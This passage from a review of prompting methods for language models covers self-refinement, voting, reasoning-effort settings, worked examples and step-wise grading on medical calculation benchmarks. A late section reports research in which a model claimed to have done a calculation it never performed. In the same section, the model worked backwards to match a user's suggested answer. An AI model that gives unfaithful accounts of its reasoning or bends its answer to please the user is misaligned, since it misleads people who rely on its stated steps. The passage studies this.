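| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

At 7B, Self-Refine trailed the vote by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH-500. In five of the six rows, it scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought while writing five to six times as many tokens. The model either left its answers unchanged or spoiled as many as it corrected. Self-Refine therefore mostly wasted tokens here without reducing accuracy, and it trailed the vote because the vote improved accuracy with the same number of tokens.

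#### Judging or counting the same eight solutions

A stricter test is possible when the model chooses the best of eight solutions. Mirzaei compared the model's choice with the most frequent answer among the same eight solutions, so any difference in results must come from the method of choosing.

| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
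| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting was clearly better at 1.5B and 3B. At 7B, the gaps of 2.0 and 1.3 points could be due to chance. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time, so it often did not judge the solutions.

The gap closed because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. The 1.5B model overruled the majority on 30 of the 150 GSM8K questions, and the 7B model on eight. At every size, when the model and the majority disagreed and exactly one was right, the model was right in no more than a third of cases. To beat the vote, it would have to be right in more than half of them. The 7B figures rest on few disagreements, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

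#### A loop that never started

Reflexion retries only if the model marks its own answer wrong. The 1.5B model marked all 300 of its answers correct, although it got about a quarter of the GSM8K questions and more than half of the MATH-500 questions wrong. Because it never retried, "Reflexion" was a single chain of thought with a short check, and it looked good in the comparison because it used little compute. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

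When Mirzaei forced the retries, Reflexion scored below the vote in all six settings, by 10.1 points for the 7B model on MATH-500. The final score alone would not have shown that the smallest model was skipping the method. The same problem could affect any self-refinement result, including those on MedCalc-Bench, where the loop stopped as soon as the model reported no error.

#### Limits of the comparison

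The models are small and date from 2024, and Mirzaei tested each method with one prompt wording and one fixed number of rounds. A better rubric for judging might help. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply favours the vote on hard problems, because a vote still works when some solutions are cut short, while a single solution cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every 7B method finished, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, and choosing the best of eight beat the vote by 2.7 points. Those questions are shorter and easier than the rest, so neither the full set nor this subset clearly gives the right comparison.

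Another choice favoured the critics, because Mirzaei counted only the tokens that a model wrote, and a model that revises must also reread its drafts. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, work out how much rereading reduces the space for reasoning when one window of W tokens has to hold everything. If the question takes q tokens, the previous draft m and fixed instructions c, a model that revises has W − q − m − c tokens left for reasoning, while an independent attempt has W − q − c. In a window of 2,000 tokens with a 100-token question, 50 tokens of instructions and a 600-token draft, that leaves 1,250 tokens instead of 1,850. The difference matters little if the window is large.

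Voting does not remove shared mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' model of voting, whether such a mistake wins depends on the gap between the chance of the right answer and the chance of the most common wrong one. Suppose a model gets a corrected sodium right 40% of the time. If half of its wrong answers agree, because they all use the old factor of 1.6, that wrong answer turns up 30% of the time and a large vote will tend to be right. If three-quarters of them agree, it turns up 45% of the time, and adding votes makes the result more likely to be wrong. School mathematics has no outdated formulas to recall, so voting's advantage there may not carry over to notes where a whole model family learned the same obsolete equation.

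### Larger and newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five more capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was SAT, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them is easy. The other tasks in the table are BBEH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge, both in multiple-choice form. The spoiling and repair rates are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

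| Model and task | First answer | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |

On SAT, the models recognised right answers almost perfectly and corrected most of the wrong ones. On the other tasks, the gains were small or absent. Haiku's result on HLE improved even though it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had very few right answers to begin with. This looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. On the BBEH puzzles, revision tended to help more with the types that two other language models had rated as easier to verify.

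These results fit Kamoi and colleagues' account of when correction works and extend it to current models. They do not show whether revision is the best use of the tokens, because Stav and colleagues did not compare it with a vote.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that larger models do score higher by refining their answers than by voting. In the test, five open models with at least 20 billion weights had the same budget for either three, six or nine independent attempts followed by a vote, or the same number of successive attempts, each building on the earlier ones. Successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 settings. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems by refining and 30.0% by voting.

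This is the best evidence against Mirzaei's conclusion, but the design allows another explanation. Every attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, and AIME problems often need long solutions. An independent attempt that hits the limit is lost, while a successive attempt can continue from where the previous one stopped. The extra accuracy may therefore come from finishing solutions rather than from finding errors in them. Qwen3-235B's gain with six attempts was much smaller on GPQA, at 12 points.

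The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with six successive attempts on AIME 2024, one table gives 66.7%, while another gives at most 56.7% across seven ways of combining the answers. The vote over independent attempts also scored 56.7%. The 10-point difference amounts to three problems on this short test.

Combining criticism with voting can also help. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) put each of eight solutions through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction before the vote. On 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy from 49.8% with a plain vote over eight solutions to 56.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 79.0% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They state that the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Each refined solution needed 13 replies from the model instead of one, so a plain vote with the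 same number of replies would have covered about 100 solutions.

Little of Bilal and colleagues' most striking gain, from 29.4% to 58.0% for the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, came from criticism, since the score reached 55.6% without that step. Mirzaei also got 58.0% from the 1.5B model by taking a plain vote over eight solutions, on 150 questions from the same set. The low starting score of 29.4% was therefore probably due to a weak baseline, which the rounds of rewriting made up for.

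*Learning to Refine* (2025) tested a variant in which a model reads several of its own solutions and writes a new one. On AIME problems, the gain over taking a vote on the same solutions tended to be larger for models with 14 billion weights or more. Unlike a model criticising a single draft, the model here can compare solutions that disagree, which gives it a hint about where an error might be.

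Part of the difficulty may depend on whether the draft is presented as the model's own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises experiments by Tsui, who placed the same error either in a model's own output or in text attributed to a user or a tool. Fourteen open models often corrected the error when it was attributed to a user or a tool but left it alone in their own output, a blind spot that averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but often did not do so without a prompt. An injected error differs from one the model makes itself, though, because a model that has stored a wrong value has no better one to switch to.

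*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad from a pipeline in which a model checks and corrects its own proofs. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline returns a solution only after it passes five checks. After a failed check, the model fixes the mistakes and the checks start again, for up to 30 rounds. An attempt ends without a solution after ten failures in a row. If no attempt succeeds, the pipeline runs more, up to 100 in parallel.

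Much of this pipeline's strength comes from being able to discard solutions that fail. It needs only one of up to 100 to survive repeated checking, while ordinary self-refinement has to return its single revised draft. A proof also gives a checker many individual steps to test. The pipeline uses far more computation than a sodium correction would.

### Calculators, tests and trained verifiers

Feedback from outside the model changes the result more reliably than better prompting does. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved their programs after seeing the results of running them, and checked their answers better with search engines and calculators. Program tests are the clearest case, since their results show whether the answer is wrong and often how. Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine gained more than 5 points on mathematics when an outside source identified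 the wrong answers, compared with 0.2 points or less without it. A real user would not have that information, but the experiment measured how much a perfect check would help.

In CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones when it checked itself with Chain-of-Verification. With RARR, a method that searches for outside evidence, it corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. By the break-even formula, the self-check raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 84%, and RARR only if it starts below about 91%.

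Training can replace an outside tool. Mirzaei cites a study in which a 7B model trained to verify solutions beat a majority vote, whereas a 7B model without this training only matched it in Mirzaei's own test. Kamoi and colleagues found that such training works but usually requires a lot of data, often more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

Kamoi and colleagues add that if a tool could have improved the first answer, a fair test must let the model use it there too. For example, a model that can use a calculator to check 0.024 × 427 can also use it to do the multiplication. Running a program is different, because the model has to write the program before it can be run.

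Each outside check also catches only certain errors. As with MedRaC, running code catches a multiplication error and looking up the formula catches an outdated factor, but neither catches a glucose value taken from the wrong hospital visit.

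## Do these strategies still matter for models that reason on their own?

Five of the eight models in the medical comparison had no built-in reasoning stage, so how much working they wrote depended largely on the prompt. Reasoning models, which now include the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic, write a chain of thought before most replies whether or not the prompt asks for one, so asking them for steps adds little. But giving them a formula they never learned is as useful as before.

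### Reasoning effort as a setting

Developers build reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers. The model usually writes its chain of thought in a separate part of the output, which providers often hide but still charge for.

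An effort setting controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max, with medium as the default. Some models also have a "none" level, which turns off hidden reasoning.

An effort level such as "high" is not comparable across models, because the same label can stand for different mechanisms. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords in the prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning. The developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, penalised solutions that went over a token budget for each problem. This training does not guarantee that a higher level will do better on every problem.

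In 2022, a user who asked for the answer alone usually got a direct answer. With many current models, the user can no longer force one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level for reasoning effort, and reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, although at lower levels it may answer an easy question at once. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. Researchers used to force direct answers by writing the start of a model's reply, but Anthropic's newer models reject requests that do this.

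### What "think step by step" still adds

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, tested chain-of-thought prompting on models with and without built-in reasoning. They asked each model the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, 25 times under each prompt. Five models had no built-in reasoning: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The three reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, and another said "Think step by step."

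The researchers ran each question 25 times to measure consistency as well as average accuracy. They counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 runs, in at least 90% of them (23 runs), and in at least 51% (13 runs). If a question passes the 51% test, a majority vote over the 25 runs would also get it right.

Average accuracy can rise while consistency falls. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all 25 runs and another in none, so its average is 50%. If written steps change these counts to 24 and 10, the average rises to 68%, but the model no longer answers either question correctly in every run. A model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only a 60% chance of passing the strictest test, which requires all 25 answers to be correct.

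This pattern appeared in the models without built-in reasoning. The step-by-step instruction raised the average score by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. On the strictest test, which counts only questions a model answers correctly every time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points, GPT-4o did not change significantly, and the other three got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, a net 34 fewer questions.

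The reasoning models changed much less on average.

| Reasoning model | Change in average accuracy | Significant changes in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9 points | none |
| o4-mini | +3.1 points | 5.6 points more questions right in most runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 points | 13.1 points fewer right in all runs, 7.1 fewer in 90% |

Replies from these models took about 10 to 20 seconds longer with the instruction, an increase of 20% to 80%. The instruction may have lengthened reasoning that was already sufficient, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, but the experiment did not test this.

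The reasoning models could reason in both conditions, so the comparison measures only the effect of the phrase, not the value of reasoning itself. The distinction also matters for ordinary models, because many of them wrote steps anyway when Meincke and colleagues left out the instruction to answer directly.

### What a higher effort setting adds

Changing the effort level has a much larger effect than adding the phrase. Sun and colleagues ran eight models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, ten times each, with the same prompt at every level. The table gives average accuracy, with a dash where a model lacks a level or they did not test it.

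| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% | – | – | 86.3% | 90.7% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
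| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | – | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | – | 97.3% | 95.3% |

For most models, turning reasoning on produced the largest gain. Beyond low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had only 3 points left to gain, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 25. The small differences between the highest effort levels could easily be due to chance, since the test has only 30 problems.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort, although the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. With reasoning set to "none", a model can still write its working in the visible reply, and the limit of 128,000 tokens left plenty of room for that, so the "none" column does not measure direct answers. Sonnet 5 may have written more working in its reply than in its hidden reasoning at low effort.

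Higher effort also cost more on problems that the model could already solve. Across the study's four benchmarks, two of which were long programming and computer tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on such problems. The model also sometimes failed at a higher level on a problem it had solved at a lower one. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low. Such reversals can happen by chance, because results vary between attempts.

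Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if a check finds the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, this cut the median cost by 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA without lowering the number of problems solved. But the check must come from outside the model, and a doctor who had a reliable way to check a corrected sodium value would seldom need the model's answer.

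#### Reliability on easy problems

Effort also matters for problems that look trivial. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models get simple questions right every time. Each question belongs to a family of four close variants, and the model answers each variant six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

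C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six right answers the chance is 1, with five it is 5/15, or 33%, and with four it is 1/15, or 7%. The family's score is the product of the four variants' chances, so a single wrong answer among the 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on this measure. On the 40 families that test mathematics and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% at extra-high effort and 57.2% at low effort. Only three of these families are plain arithmetic. Most involve editing strings, sorting or obeying restrictions, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The result therefore suggests that low effort is risky on fiddly tasks, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would get a sodium correction wrong.

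#### Where more effort runs out

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on working out the order of items from a long list of statements about which is in front of which. At medium and high effort, the model's scores were nearly perfect up to 1,024 items. With 2,048 items, its accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original wording but 65.0% on an equivalent version of the same problems.

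More effort can even lower accuracy. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning with 200 questions, each about a sequence of six events. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 15.5% of the sequences fully right at low effort, 21.5% at medium and 8.0% at high, although it used only about 9% more reasoning tokens at high than at medium. GPT-6.1 Sol improved with each increase in effort, from 59.5% to 67.0% to 74.0%.

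None of these studies tested medical calculations at different effort levels. The arithmetic in a sodium correction is far easier than an AIME problem, so a strong model could probably do it at low effort. Higher effort might help more with a long scoring rule or a note that describes several visits.

### Retrieved examples and reasoning models

Medprompt, which combines retrieved examples, chain of thought and a vote, raised GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2%. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and two months later *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the new model still needed the method.

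| Test | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

With a plain prompt, o1-preview beat the full Medprompt method on most tests, including MedQA, where it also cost less. The Japanese exam is useful evidence because it took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the questions. On MedQA, the model may have come close to the highest possible score, since some of the questions have wrong or ambiguous answers.

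Nori and colleagues then tested each part of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Adding five examples significantly lowered its MedQA score over three runs. On the other tests, examples had mixed effects and lowered the average score. They suggest that "multiple similar examples" confused the model, which implies that they chose the examples by similarity, as in the original Medprompt.

Voting over several answers raised the score on every test but made the method expensive. On MedQA, GPT-4o scored 88% with a few examples for about $5 and 92% with Medprompt for about $50, while o1-preview scored 96% by voting over five answers for about $500.

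The wording of a prompt could still change how long o1-preview reasoned. One prompt claimed there was an emergency and asked for the fastest possible answer, while another told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt led to more reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with it. Today a user would normally control the amount of reasoning with the effort setting.

### Why later results on examples disagree

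*From Harm to Help* reported similar losses with small open reasoning models. For each test problem, Wang and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve the closest problems from a collection of 114,000, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Some of the tested models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the losses occurred even when the style of reasoning was familiar.

One of their two detailed cases is less convincing than it looks. The new problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The model copied the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18 from the example, which the researchers call a misapplied shortcut. But divisibility by 11 requires this split here, because the digits add up to 36 and no other split gives a difference between the two groups that is a multiple of 11. If the model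 went wrong, it did so in a later step.

The researchers also found a way to make examples useful. The model compares the example with the new problem, notes which methods carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the example's solution. On AIME 2025, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 34.0% to 48.0%. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points, which is less than one problem out of 30.

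*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite result for DeepSeek-R1 models of several sizes. On AIME 2024, a single example gave the best or nearly the best score for most of them, and two or three examples often did worse than one. The reported gains over a direct prompt reach 467% for the 32-billion-parameter model. That multiplies the score by 5.67, so the direct prompt scored at most 17.6%. This is very low for a reasoning model of that size, and the direct prompt may have cut its reasoning short. If so, the gain would come mostly from restoring the reasoning.

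Examples can still help a recent model when its reasoning is off. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra on a pattern-completion task built on networks of linked words. With reasoning effort set to "none" and replies limited to 16 tokens, examples improved the model's accuracy substantially, to more than 80% with 32 examples.

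Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the examples contain. A solved exam question about another patient tells a strong model little that it doesn't already know. But in tests by Jang and colleagues, examples of the exact procedure helped GPT-5.2 greatly, even though it reasoned in every condition. For a medical calculation, an example that uses the right calculator is therefore likely to remain useful, while one chosen only because the patient is similar may distract the model.

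### What developers recommend

Developers' guides for current models agree that users should stop prescribing each step, but they report few of the tests behind their recommendations. Anthropic says that a general request to think thoroughly often works better than a hand-written plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises users to describe the outcome they want, because detailed instructions written for older models can add noise or make answers mechanical. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still tells users to supply background knowledge, firm constraints and criteria for success.

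Step-by-step prompts are now mainly a fallback. Anthropic suggests them when reasoning is off, and warns that some models may refuse to write their reasoning into the reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that OpenAI similarly said prompts could still make GPT-5.1 plan more carefully with reasoning off.

Anthropic is more positive about examples than the o1-preview results would suggest. It calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format and says that they also shape how a model reasons. It recommends varying the examples so that the model does not copy an accidental pattern, and giving the problem, the method and the expected answer in each. This format suits calculations well because the method can state the formula.

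The advice on self-checking depends on the model. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria and says this reliably catches errors in mathematics. For Claude Opus 5, however, it tells users to delete such instructions, because the model already checks its work and extra requests only add tokens and delay. The studies of self-refinement found little benefit from criticism without outside information, but stated criteria do supply some. For example, "Check that both values come from the admission blood test" gives the model a specific error to look for, unlike "check your answer".

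OpenAI suggests starting GPT-5.6 at medium effort and moving to high or extra-high only if tests on the user's own tasks show a gain. It advises users switching from an older model to keep their current effort level and also try the one below it.

### What a prompt can still supply

A prompt for the sodium problem can now leave out the request for steps and use the space for facts.

> A prompt for a reasoning model might read: "[Patient note.] Calculate his corrected sodium at admission as measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100), with sodium in mmol/L and glucose in mg/dL. Take both values from the first blood test after he arrived. Run the calculation in Python and give the result in mmol/L to one decimal place."

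Krohn-Grimberghe's open-book test suggests that the formula is the most valuable part of the prompt. Stating it also settles which sodium factor to use, so a model that reasons at length has less need to compare alternatives.

Many countries report glucose in mmol/L, so this patient's 527 mg/dL would appear there as about 29.3. If the model put 29.3 into the formula without converting it, it would get 125.3, which is lower than the measured sodium and far from the correct 137.2. Naming the unit beside each input shows the model that it must first multiply the glucose value by 18.

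The prompt should also state the required precision. Otherwise, 137, 137.2 and 137.248 are all reasonable answers, and a strict marking script might accept only one. For a formula with several steps, the prompt should say to round only at the end, since rounding intermediate results can change the last digit.

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic in its hidden reasoning. The developer has to connect a code tool and mention it in the prompt. Anthropic advises naming the tool explicitly, because its models follow instructions closely and may otherwise only suggest an action. Code makes little difference for the three operations in this problem, but it helps more with formulas that have fractional powers, where a higher effort setting would only lengthen the manual calculation.

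## Does a right answer mean the steps were right?

Wang and colleagues describe a wrong sodium calculation, 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432. The answer still counts as correct on MedCalc-Bench, which accepts any answer from 130.39 to 144.11 for this patient.

The same wrong equation would pass for almost any patient with high blood glucose. It gives the same result as the right one at a glucose of 300 mg/dL, and the difference between them grows slowly on either side. With a measured sodium of 127, the wrong equation stays within the 5% tolerance up to a glucose of about 1,270. At a glucose below about 378, a reply that repeated the measured 127 would also pass. A 5% margin may suit a drug dose, which can vary tenfold between patients. But sodium in healthy people lies between about 135 and 145, and the 5% margin accepts a wider range than that.

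### Step-wise grading

Step-wise grading catches this error. The table shows how each of its four checks works, with a DeepSeek model as judge.

| Check | What the judge does | Verdict on the 135.432 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Compares the equation with a reference list for the 55 calculators | Wrong: factor of 0.016, no subtraction of 100 |
| Extracted values | Compares the inputs with those in the dataset | Right: sodium 127, glucose 527 |
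| Arithmetic | Checks each operation without seeing the answer key | Right: 0.016 × 527 = 8.432 |
| Final answer | Compares the result with the answer key | Wrong: 135.43 against 137.25 |

Under this grading, GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. About 590 of its 940 solutions had ended in an acceptable number, and about 180 of those now failed.

Some of the 180 may contain no wrong step, because the limits on the final answer also changed. Wang and colleagues write that an answer with two decimal places must be within 0.005 of the reference, and an answer with one decimal place within 0.05. A model that rounded 137.248 to 137.25 and then to 137.3 would fail. But their published prompt tells the judge to accept answers rounded to the nearest integer, along with "reasonable computational deviations". A judge that followed this prompt would pass 137.3 and might pass 138.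 It is therefore unclear how strict the check was and how much of the 19-point drop comes from faulty reasoning.

If a formula has separate versions for men and women, the judge has to accept either one in the formula check, so only a later check could catch a solution that used the male version for a woman.

### How reliable is the judge?

Two medical experts and two students from related fields marked 46 solutions by hand. The table shows how often pairs of markers gave the same verdict.

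| Check | Judge and expert | Two experts | Expert and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 90.2% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Extracted values | 78.3% | 84.8% | 78.1% |
| Arithmetic | 88.1% | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Final answer | 97.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% |

The judge agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, except on extracted values, where it agreed somewhat less often. These figures come from only 46 solutions and have standard errors of up to 6 points. Some of the raw agreement could also be chance, since two markers who each passed 85% of steps at random would agree 74.5% of the time.

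A solution must pass all four checks, so small disagreements add up. If disagreements on the four checks were independent of each other, the judge and an expert would agree on all four for about 61% of solutions, as would the two experts. Wang and colleagues do not report agreement on the overall verdict, which would probably be higher because two markers can fail the same solution for different reasons.

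The sample also represents the five prompting strategies poorly. It covers five calculators, and 35 of the 50 solutions first chosen came from a method that writes code. The formula and inputs are easier to see in a short program than in a paragraph of working, so the judge may be less reliable on ordinary chains of thought.

The score also depends on the judge. MedRaC without its code step scored 53.1% with a DeepSeek judge, which rejected the arithmetic much more often than GPT-4.1 did. If the extra solutions whose arithmetic GPT-4.1 accepted also passed the final check, the score would rise to about 67%. A strict judge also favours replies that show less working, because they contain fewer operations it could mark wrong. This could help self-refinement, whose final replies seem to show less working than those of the other strategies.

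### Errors in the answer key

Step-wise grading still depends on the benchmark's own values and answers, and many of these are wrong. Some of the 108 problems that Wang and colleagues removed came from faulty calculators. The answer key for the APACHE II score, which measures how ill an intensive-care patient is, gave 4 points for an oxygen measurement that should earn 3. In the due-date calculator, a mistyped equation made every answer wrong.

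Most of the code errors that Krohn-Grimberghe found are not among Wang and colleagues' reasons for removing problems. One kidney equation had a coefficient of 0.7 for men instead of 0.9. Wang and colleagues kept the Charlson index, a score for a patient's other illnesses, in which a misspelt word cancelled the points for liver disease.

Ye and colleagues describe other kinds of fault. In one record, the value stored for albumin, a blood protein, was physiologically impossible, and GPT-4 had probably confused it with haemoglobin. Another record asked for a sodium correction for high glucose, although the patient's glucose was low. The right answer is that the correction does not apply, but the answer key gives a number.

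Their audit gives a rough idea of how many wrong answers remain after the cleaning. They flagged 286 test problems, and physicians agreed with the original answer in a fifth of the flagged cases they reworked. If that share holds for all 286, about 229 answers were wrong. Even if all 108 removed problems were among those 229, about 120 wrong answers would remain, or 13% of the 940 problems.

Ye and colleagues ran four frontier models on 887 problems and found that errors in the original answers lowered the models' measured accuracy by 16 to 23 points.

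How errors in the answer key affect a comparison of strategies depends on the kind of error. If 13% of the key's answers are wrong and no strategy ever matches them, every score shrinks by 13%, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 17.4 and the ranking stays the same. But a systematic error can favour one strategy. The code for morphine equivalents multiplied the patch dose of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, by 0.13 instead of 2.4. For a patch that delivers 50 micrograms an hour, it gives 6.5 mg of morphine a day instead of 120 mg. A model shown a worked example built from this code would learn the factor of 0.13 and match the key, while a model that recalled 2.4 through chain of thought would be marked wrong.

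Errors like this could partly explain why the worked example did so much better than chain of thought on the clinical pharmacology problems, though nobody has measured how much they contributed.

A training experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that models can pick up such patterns. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the original answers and another on their recomputed answers. On the 50 problems that physicians had worked, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, and the other averaged 51.9%. Random mistakes in the answer key would mostly slow training, whereas a consistent mistake teaches the model a wrong rule. A worked example with the same mistake could pass on that rule within a single prompt.

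Models that write out their steps may lose more marks than others on questions with no valid answer. Ye and colleagues concluded that 66 of the 887 problems had no computable answer. A model that writes out its working has more chance to notice a missing value and decline to answer, which counts as wrong under the original answer key.

### Do the steps show how the model got the answer?

A solution can pass all four checks and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

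Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using a rough estimate and a last-digit lookup. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing it.

They also compared an easy problem with a hard one. For the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity included the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily compute, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards from it. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8.

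These are again only a few selected prompts, but a doctor who writes "I get about 134, please confirm" might receive working that uses the older sodium factor to reach 134.

#### Changing a step to see what happens

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested on a larger scale whether a model's written steps determine its answer. They took problems that Google's Gemma 2 9B had solved in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In GSM8K's school problems, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a false statement or a faulty argument.

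| Test | Gemma's usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed errors less often.

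The last column is the most reliable, because two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error. The distinction between ignoring the error and correcting it is much less clear. Among continuations that did not follow the error, the judge labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% as ignoring it, depending on the wording of its prompt.

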